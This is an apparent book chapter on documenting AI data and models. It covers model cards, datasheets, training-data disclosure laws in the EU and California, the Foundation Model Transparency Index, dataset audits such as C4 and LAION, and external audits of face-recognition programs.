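Bender and Friedman wanted a data statement to describe the people who labeled the data, because labels can depend on who assigns them. Someone who does not speak a dialect may mark a friendly remark in it as an insult, and a program trained on those labels will do the same. Bender and Friedman also suggested a short version of the statement, 60 to 100 words long, which researchers could repeat in every article that used the data.

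The most demanding part of a model card is the breakdown of accuracy by group and by combinations of groups, such as older men. If Microsoft had followed this format for its face program, it would have had to report the high error rate for darker-skinned women next to the average. Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a smile-detection program and found that it was unusually likely to be wrong when it judged an older man to be smiling. Developers can produce this breakdown only if their test data record people's groups, and *Model Cards for Model Reporting* acknowledges that such test sets were not yet common.

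### A card for a sepsis predictor

A complete card has nine sections, as *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains. This one describes a hypothetical program that warns hospital staff about sepsis:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1.0, a combination of decision trees, released in March 2024. Contact: the vendor's safety team |
| Intended use | To alert ward nurses to adult patients who may have sepsis. Not for children or emergency departments |
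| Factors | Age and sex |
| Metrics | Share of sepsis cases flagged at any time during the stay; share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
| Evaluation data | 40,000 stays, set aside at random from the same hospitals. Billing codes show sepsis in 2,800 (7%) |
| Training data | 160,000 stays at three university hospitals, 2019 to 2022. Inputs include vital signs, laboratory results and antibiotic orders |
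| Quantitative analyses | Flagged 70% of sepsis cases (80% under age 70, 62.5% from 70 up; no difference by sex). Of flagged patients, 26% had sepsis |
| Ethical considerations | A missed case may delay treatment. False alerts may tire staff |
| Caveats and recommendations | Not tested at other hospitals |

A careful buyer could find several problems here. The vendor has done no external validation, and the program works less well for older patients. The program uses antibiotic orders as an input, and its evaluation counts alerts at any time during the stay, so, like Epic's first sepsis model, it may get credit for alerts that came too late. The vendor also set aside test data by stay rather than by patient, so the same patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets.

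The buyer can also estimate how the program would do at a hospital with fewer cases. If $s$ is the share of sepsis cases it flags, $f$ the share of other patients it flags and $p$ the share of patients who have sepsis, then

$$\text{share of flagged patients with sepsis} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The program flagged 1,960 of the 2,800 patients with sepsis (70%), and they made up 26% of everyone it flagged. It therefore also flagged about 5,580 of the 37,200 patients without sepsis, which makes $f$ 15%. At a hospital where only 2% of patients have sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it would fall to 0.014/(0.014 + 0.147), or about 9%, even if $s$ and $f$ stayed the same, and nurses would see about ten false alerts for every true one.

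Other failures would stay hidden. The card has no section for what the model has learned, so a pattern like the one that made asthma look protective would not appear. Because the vendor chose to report results by age and sex, a buyer would not learn if the program did badly for another group, such as cancer patients. The card would not show whether the vendor had fitted 100 versions and kept the one with the best score. The figures come from the vendor, so a buyer who has only the card must take them on trust.

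### What developers write in practice

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, displays each model's card on its page. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?* (2024), examined 74,970 models there and found cards for 32,111 of them (42.8%), which accounted for 90.5% of downloads. But developers had filled in the section on training in about 74% of the cards, the one on limitations in about 17% and the one on evaluation in about 15%. Only 37.8% of the completed evaluation sections described the test data, so about 6% of all cards gave readers the information they needed there to recognize a weak test.

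Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Downloads of those models then increased moderately, which suggests that developers might benefit from writing such cards.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1,247,149 cards on the site and found that 67% of models had one by 2025. Half of the cards had fewer than about 238 words, not much more than the sepsis card, and the shortest had 11 characters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and performance measures, about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses, and about 20% included anything on interpretability. The sample is small, but Liang's much larger one also showed that developers describe how they built a model more readily than where it fails.

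Some cards are close copies of others, and many are incomplete. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) collected the human-written cards of the 10,000 most downloaded models as a standard for judging cards written by language models. Most were incomplete, so it could use only the best ones.

The records for datasets had similar gaps. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. On the popular sites that host such data, more than 70% of the datasets had no stated licence, and more than half of the licences listed were wrong. A company could easily train a commercial model on text released only for research. The group reduced the share without a known licence to about 30% by checking the original articles and web pages. Its audit shows that researchers can recover much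 missing documentation later, at least when someone once wrote the information down.

*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) notes that the articles on datasheets and model cards have each received over 2,000 citations, but cites research that found such records inconsistent, incomplete and without a clear purpose or incentive. Developers have little reason to write good records because they do the work while most of the benefit goes to strangers. An honest list of weaknesses may also drive customers to a competitor who lists none.

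Researchers have kept proposing new formats. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that model cards predate general-purpose models and have no proper place for safety test results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) links reported scores to descriptions of the tests and records of the test runs, and would continuously track how much developers publish. The standard is deliberately permissive, which may encourage people to use it but also allows developers to leave the form as empty as a model card. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register a training dataset internally unless it has a datasheet.

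### Are the records too tidy?

Even a complete card may mislead if someone writes it after the work is over. People forget their dead ends or see no reason to mention them, and a series of accidents and compromises then looks like a plan. These omissions can also affect the evidence, because the best of 100 models needs a wider margin of error than a single model chosen in advance. If a developer reports the best model's score accurately but doesn't mention the others, readers will use too narrow a margin.

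The people who fill in the form may not know everything about how the data was labeled either. Milagros Miceli and colleagues interviewed workers at image-labeling companies and found that they largely applied categories their clients had imposed. A datasheet that described only the workers' backgrounds would omit the main reason the images were labeled as they were.

In 1986 the software engineers David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that although nobody designs software in a fully rational order, engineers should write the documentation as if they had. They pointed out that mathematicians publish the polished proof and leave out the order in which they found it. Someone who wants to use a program needs to know how it works now, not how it was developed. But Parnas and Clements also wanted engineers to record which alternatives they had rejected and why, and model cards have no section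 for that.

It is better to write the record during the work. Gebru and colleagues advise dataset creators to read the questions before collecting any data, so that the answers can still change what they do. They also oppose automating the process, because it is partly meant to make people think. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes DocML, a tool that reminds data scientists to fill in the sections of a model card while they write the model's code. A laboratory study found that it improved the documentation.

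Software can also save the settings and score of every model a team fits, which would show that the team had fitted 100. Few readers want to read such a log, but a card could include the number of models fitted. This seems to answer the objection about failed attempts. Logging does less to document decisions made in meetings or by email, such as the choice to predict cost.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

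The EU's AI Act turns much of this into law for the systems it lists as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers to manage their data in a documented way and to account for where it came from, the original purpose of collecting any personal data, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what they assume it measures. The makers of the patient-selection software would have had to state their assumption that cost represents need. Developers must also look for gaps and likely biases. The data has to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also take into account the place and setting where people will use the system, so a sepsis predictor fitted only to data from university hospitals might not be suitable for a rural one.

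Article 11 requires the developer to prepare technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. An annex lists the contents, including what the system is designed to optimise, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The annex uses the word "datasheets" for the descriptions of training data.

Under Article 12, the system must automatically log events while it is in use. Developers and the organisations that use the system must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Such records can reveal how often people overrule a system. In the United States, Medicare has been testing AI from six vendors that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health AI, reports that the AI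 approved 62% of requests in Texas and that approvals reached 84% after clinicians had reviewed the rest, citing records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians therefore reversed 22 of every 38 cases that the AI had not approved, or 58%, a figure that a model card written before the launch could not have contained.

Article 13 requires a developer to give its customers instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may become dangerous, how well it works for particular groups where appropriate, and how people should supervise it. These instructions are close to a model card with legal force, and a lender like OQ's would have to be given this information about the score it bought. OQ herself would not receive the instructions or the technical documentation, which goes to the authorities when they ask for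 it, so she would have to rely on her right to an explanation.

None of these duties is in force yet for high-risk systems. The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 became law as Regulation 2026/1744, which the Council and Parliament adopted on 29 May 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026. These are the old and new dates:

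| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The technical standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. If a developer follows an official standard, the law presumes that its system complies. Without one, the developer has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation.

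Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU has only postponed the problem, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the amendments are mostly cosmetic. People who want stronger rules have a different reason to worry about the delay. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The delay therefore lets companies sell more systems that may never need the documentation.

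### American health software, 2023 to 2026

A similar duty took effect in the United States well before it did in Europe, but only for health software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to the National Law Review. In late 2023 ONC finalised a rule that required developers of certified software with a predictive tool to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes, by the start of 2025. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

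The attributes overlap with much of what a model card contains. They include who developed and paid for the tool, what its output represents, which patients it is for, how well the training data match the intended setting, and how the developer tested it and will monitor it. ONC also wanted the results of external validation and references to any studies of the tool's effect on patients. A developer who had no external results could comply without doing the test by marking the entry as unavailable, which would at least show the buyer that the results were missing.

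The rule would have exposed some of the problems with Epic's first sepsis model. Hospitals could have seen whether anyone outside the company had tested the model and how well it performed. But the rule required developers to disclose whether a tool used characteristics such as race, sex and date of birth, not every input, so Epic could have left out the antibiotic orders. The attribute describing a tool's output would have been more useful to buyers of the patient-selection software.

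In December 2025 ONC proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* called the AI model card requirements. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. In February the California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the plan and compared the attributes to a nutrition label.

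ONC's final rule, released on 26 October 2026, repeals the source attributes and the requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It removes only 14 criteria and keeps many of the others that ONC had planned to abolish. The repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, a date confirmed in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The government estimates that the whole rule, including its other changes to certification, will save $1.55 billion.

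According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the repeal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. A large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers had always been the staff who choose, buy and oversee a hospital's software, not clinicians at the bedside.

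The commenters seem to have the stronger argument. A nurse who gets an alert has a patient to attend to, but a purchasing committee can spend weeks on a tool and use the attributes to decide whether to test it locally. How often clinicians click on a card is therefore poor evidence of its value. But a committee's need for the information does not prove that committees used it, and the rule was in force for less than two years. The agency's point about other regulators is also weak, because many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The discrimination rule calls for hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that may discriminate, which will be harder without the developer's data on how a tool performs for different groups.

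Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their purchase contracts, and Nonalgorithmic recommends that they demand them again with every model update. A large hospital system may well succeed, but a small one that depends on a single vendor for all its patient records has less bargaining power.

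## What developers of large models disclose about training data, 2020 to 2026

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. It included a table of the text that went into the model, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Source | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, after filtering | 410 | 60% |
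| WebText2, pages that Reddit users had linked to | 19 | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3% |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens and listed the datasets in a table in its 2020 paper. A reader could work out from the table that training had used Wikipedia about three times over but less than half of the Common Crawl text. OpenAI also measured how many of its test questions appeared in the training text, and admitted that a bug had left some of them in. The paper did not identify the books in two of the datasets, Books1 and Books2.

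In February 2023, Meta published a similar table for its first Llama model, listing seven sources. Some of the text came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that a programmer had taken from a pirate library.

A month later OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4. The report was almost 100 pages long, but it described the training data only as publicly available material, such as text from the internet, and material licensed from other companies. OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power, the training method and how it built the dataset. In July Meta described the data for Llama 2 as a new mix of publicly available sources, but did not include a table of them.

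### The reasons for silence

In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding details about the training data. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to matter more later.

The competitive reason for secrecy is plausible. Anyone can download web pages, but finding out which ones to keep, and how often to use each source, takes many expensive experiments. This justifies keeping the filter settings secret, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to name the main sources. Secrecy also protected OpenAI's lead only briefly. Anthropic and Google had comparable models within about a year, though they might have caught up sooner if OpenAI had disclosed how it selected and mixed its data.

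The safety argument for secrecy is that publishing how a model was built would help careless or malicious people build powerful models. This argument applies much better to the architecture and training method than to a list of websites. Secrecy about data can also hide whether a developer has taken a precaution. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports disclosure laws, argues that removing certain texts from the training data is probably the best safeguard against a model that helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this.

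Critics suspect a third reason, which is that authors can sue if they learn that a company used their books. In July 2023 three authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta, and their complaint cited the reference to Books3 in Meta's paper. Anthropic later settled a suit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) concludes that such litigation discourages companies from disclosing their data. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data.

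Copyright cannot be the whole explanation either. Developers also withhold how much computing power they used, which poses no copyright risk. And of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined, only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although a licence is a good defence against a copyright claim. Competition and confidential contracts explain these omissions better. Safety seems to be the weakest of the three explanations for why companies withhold their sources.

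### What outsiders found in open datasets

Two public datasets give an idea of what the secret ones might contain. Google built the first, C4, in 2019 from one month of Common Crawl. Google cleaned the text with simple rules, one of which discarded any page containing a word from a list of about 400 obscene terms. C4 later supplied 15% of the training text for the first Llama.

In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published an audit of C4. The website that contributed the most text was Google's patent archive, which included many machine-translated or scanned documents with errors. The list of obscene words used to filter the dataset had also removed much text that wasn't obscene. It discarded 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in white-aligned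 English. These figures are approximate because a program estimated the dialects from word choice, but the gap is large. The auditors could measure it only because Google had published its filtering rules, which let them rebuild the dataset without the word list and examine what the list had removed.

In 2023 the Washington Post ranked the 15 million websites in C4. A notorious market for pirated e-books came 190th, and two sites with copies of state voter records were in the top 100. The copyright symbol appeared more than 200 million times in the dataset.

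Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for the answers to well-known tests of language models. For one test, in which a model has to summarise posts from Reddit, about a quarter of the correct summaries were in the dataset. This is a form of the leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan found across the sciences. If a model has memorised a fraction $c$ of the answers and gets a fraction $a$ of the remaining questions right by ability, its score is

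$$s = c + (1-c)\,a \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

If a developer reports a score of 70%, but 25% of the test answers were in the training data and the model memorised them all, its accuracy on new questions is 0.45/0.75, or 60%. A buyer who knows only that the overlap is between 0% and 30% can conclude that the accuracy is between 57% and 70%, but can't tell whether the model is better than a rival that scores 65% with no overlap.

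The second dataset, LAION-5B, was a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption. A German nonprofit released it in 2022, and Stability AI used part of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. He compared the images' digital fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, searched for close matches, and passed suspected cases to child protection organisations for confirmation, without viewing the images himself. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and the organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and fingerprint matching can detect only images that somebody has already reported.

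That is about one entry in 1.8 million. Someone who checked 10,000 images at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing one, so such a problem is almost impossible to find without the complete list. LAION withdrew the dataset, then released a cleaned version in August 2024.

These audits embarrassed the organisations that had published their data. A company with an unpublished collection of web images may have the same problem, but outsiders cannot check. This difference gives developers another reason not to publish their data.

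### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to give companies an incentive to disclose more by ranking them. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators in the latest edition, from December 2025, include whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data, discloses how much computing power it used to train the model, and publishes its policy on whistleblowers.

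*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and the paper by Wan and colleagues give these results:

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Stanford's announcement had the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The individual scores are more varied than that suggests:

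| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

Much of the fall in the average score from 58 to 41 comes from a change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5, and some of the best performers of 2024 were no longer in the Index. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell 6 points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points overall.

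The researchers had also rewritten the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the rest were revised. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few became easier because they now covered only the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

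A company's score also depends partly on how much effort it puts into taking part. In 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports for the Index, and each published new information on about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies and seven agreed to take part. For six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, the researchers searched for public information with the help of an AI agent, so a company can lose a point if it published something where it is hard to find. The researchers then let all 13 companies respond to their draft scores, and the responses raised the average by almost 10 points.

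Another likely cause of Mistral's fall is that the researchers scored a small model with downloadable weights in 2024 and a closed commercial one, Medium 3, in 2025. Meta's 29-point fall is harder to excuse, because the company submitted a report and released the weights of the scored model in both years. Changes of method also cannot explain direct reversals, such as AI21 Labs disclosing its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Some companies did become more secretive, but the Index cannot show that the industry as a whole became 17 points less open.

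Companies scored poorly on training data in all three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2025 they got 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, such as its size and the languages in it, and eight of the 13 got none. They got 31% for disclosing how they had acquired the data, mostly because of IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer. Twelve companies published test results for their models' abilities, but none adequately disclosed how far the tests overlapped with the training data. Buyers therefore could not tell from these disclosures whether a model had scored well because it had been trained on the test questions.

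Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that secrecy is largely a choice, since nothing prevented IBM from disclosing nearly everything. This is partly convincing, but IBM sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying, and it put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million. OpenAI would reveal more to competitors by being equally open about a far more expensive model. The Index also gives the same credit for disclosing an organisation chart as for disclosing the size of the dataset. It rewards disclosure regardless of whether the practice disclosed is good, so a company could get a point for admitting that it had trained on pirated books.

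### Disclosure by law

Legislators in California and the EU have decided not to leave the choice to companies. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, point out that it also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune somebody else's model. The summary must cover 12 topics:

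1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
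9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used the datasets
12. whether it used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

California's AB 2013 does not define "high-level" and has no penalties of its own. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the state would probably have to enforce it by suing under its general law against unfair competition.

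The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission defined the level of detail in a template issued in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the 10% of scraped domains that supplied the most text or images (smaller firms can list fewer). They must also describe how they respected opt-outs by website owners. For data licensed from rights holders, they need only confirm that they have such licences.

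A list of websites would let a newspaper find out whether a developer had scraped its site heavily. The template is much vaguer about quantities. For text, developers choose one of three size ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3 and Llama 2 would both fall in that range, although Llama 2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. OpenAI seems to have had that date in mind, since the first versions of its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026. Its September summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers all later releases in that model's lifecycle, so OpenAI may not publish a new summary when it updates the model.

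### What companies published in California

The first training data summaries published under California's disclosure law were very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* attributes the data to public sources, partners, users, human trainers and synthetic generation. It gives the size as trillions of tokens and the purpose as helping OpenAI's systems "better understand human language and the world". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, categories that could describe the training data of almost any language model. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's summary was also broad. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to copy these early examples.

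OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more about GPT-3's training data in 2020 than it does in its summary under the Californian law. The 2020 table showed how much text came from each source, while the summary groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems into a few kinds. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator who wants to know whether a company used one of her drawings might get a source and a range of dates to investigate. However, the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

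A stronger duty to disclose would not necessarily produce reliable answers either. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta told the plaintiffs that it had trained its AI on nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were only nine, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Without the dataset, neither the judge nor the plaintiffs could count the issues.

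### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of data is a trade secret that the state may not take without paying for it, that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

American courts apply different tests to laws that compel speech, depending on the kind of speech. A state usually needs a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn law, and xAI wants the courts to apply this test. For advertising and other commercial speech, the state needs only a substantial interest and a law that advances it without going further than necessary. The test is easiest to meet when the state requires businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, as on a food label.

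On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied the middle test. xAI had argued that the information had no clear value to consumers. Bernal replied, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), that "it strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it to evaluate a model. He rejected the trade-secret claim for now because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports, and had not identified a particular secret that it would have to reveal. However, MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as finding "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

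The company appealed, and three judges of the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten other laws that require AI companies to disclose information, including laws on the safety of the most capable models.

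The law's requirement of a "high-level" summary creates a difficulty for both xAI and California. If a summary like OpenAI's satisfies the law, xAI can comply without revealing anything valuable, as Sokhansanj observes, and its trade-secret claim is weak. But a summary too general to help rivals will not help consumers much either, which weakens the state's claim that the law serves them. If California required enough detail to be useful, xAI would have a better case. xAI also has a point about older models, because it collected some of the data before it could have known that it would have to describe them.

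### Are lists of contents enough?

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that more detailed summaries would make companies accountable. A list of contents does not explain why a company included something, what it rejected, or how anyone could object. For example, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, and no outsider knows how these select pages. Research on other crawlers suggests they can favour older, well-connected, English-language sites. Like critics of datasheets, Orr also thinks developers describe their process afterwards as more orderly than it was.

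An inventory of the C4 dataset, however detailed, would not show the text that the list of obscene words had removed. The C4 audit therefore depended on having the rule itself. California requires developers to disclose how and why they cleaned their data, but that requirement is too general to guarantee that they will disclose such rules.

But a developer's reasons for its choices can't replace a list of what the data contains. Google presumably used the word list to keep out pornography and abuse, which sounds sensible, but nobody reading that reason would have guessed what else the list did. LAION never decided to include illegal images, so it had no reason for including them that it could have disclosed. Companies write their own explanations, and outsiders can check them only against the data. A list of contents also helps people who don't care about the developer's motives, such as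 a novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the dataset, or a hospital choosing a model that wants to know whether the test questions are in it.

Supporters of the Californian law argue more modestly that some information is better than none. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief to the appeals court, argues that a few large companies control what the public can learn about systems that many people use every day. That is a good reason for a disclosure law, but it does not show that summaries as general as the first ones are very useful.

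### Models with searchable data

A few developers publish everything. The Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers audited C4, has released a series of language models called OLMo together with the weights, the code and the full training data. In 2025 it added a tool called OLMoTrace, which looks for the sources of a model's answers:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that also appears, word for word, somewhere in the training data.
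2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, since a common phrase could have come from anywhere.
3. It retrieves documents that contain them and puts those most relevant to the answer first.

The search covers trillions of tokens but takes only seconds, because the institute has prepared an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, a program checks the middle of the index, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats the process on what remains. For 4 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

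A user who gets a surprising claim from the model can see whether it repeats a web page and judge whether the page is trustworthy. A researcher can look for test questions in the training data and correct the model's test score. A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, since the model might have produced the same words without it. The tool also cannot find a source that the model has paraphrased.

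Very few models can be searched like this. Developers often call a model "open" when they have released only its weights, so others can run and modify it but learn almost nothing about the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires developers to release the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not always the data themselves. In August 2026 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, checked 16 notable open releases against this definition for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none included the required information about the data. Mozilla does mention a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code.

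The Swiss consortium and the Allen Institute are public or nonprofit bodies with no lead over competitors to protect. Their models are less capable than the best commercial ones, so a business that needs the strongest model cannot currently get one with searchable training data. Some companies could not lawfully publish their datasets, because a licence to train on a newspaper's archive does not include the right to distribute it. Those companies could still let an outside researcher search the data on company computers and publish the results. The Index has an indicator for giving a third party direct access to the data, and only IBM met it in 2025.

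## Audits and clinical trials as outside evidence, 2019 to 2026

A researcher who searches a company's training data on the company's own computers is doing part of an audit. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe a full one. They were mostly Google employees, and they wrote the procedure for companies that want to examine their own systems before launch. It has five stages:

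1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the system is for, whom it might harm and which principles it has to meet.
2. **Mapping.** They find out who built each part, interview those people, and start a list of the ways the system could fail.
3. **Collecting documents.** They gather datasheets, model cards and design records, and can make the team write any that are missing.
4. **Testing.** They try inputs chosen to provoke the failures on the list, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
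5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional consultancy whose client wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Mapping shows that the booth may fail people who smile differently, such as some autistic people. The datasheet shows that only 22% of the faces in the training data belong to people over 46. The auditors and engineers could then agree to add photographs of the missing groups and to leave the automatic trigger off by default. A second client wants software to screen for child abuse, where a missed case could leave a child dead and a false alarm could break up a family. The consultancy might turn down this work after the audit.

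The procedure sets no threshold for acceptable performance. If the booth works less well for older customers, auditors have no standard for how large a gap to accept. In aviation, by contrast, a critical system may fail at most once in a billion hours of use. Raji and colleagues hope that similar thresholds will emerge for fairness, but until they do, two auditors could make the same measurements and reach opposite conclusions.

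Internal auditors can see everything and can act before anyone is hurt, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. Raji and colleagues admit that their audits could turn into reputation management. External auditors are more independent, but they usually arrive after launch and can't order fixes.

### Testing the face programs again

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, checked whether companies had responded to an external audit. The Gender Shades researchers, who had found high error rates for darker-skinned women, sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ in December 2017. They named the companies publicly two months later. All three released new versions within about six months of receiving the results. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through these versions, and through programs from Amazon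 and Kairos that the first audit had not covered. The table gives the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the group each program handled worst and the group it handled best:

| Program | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

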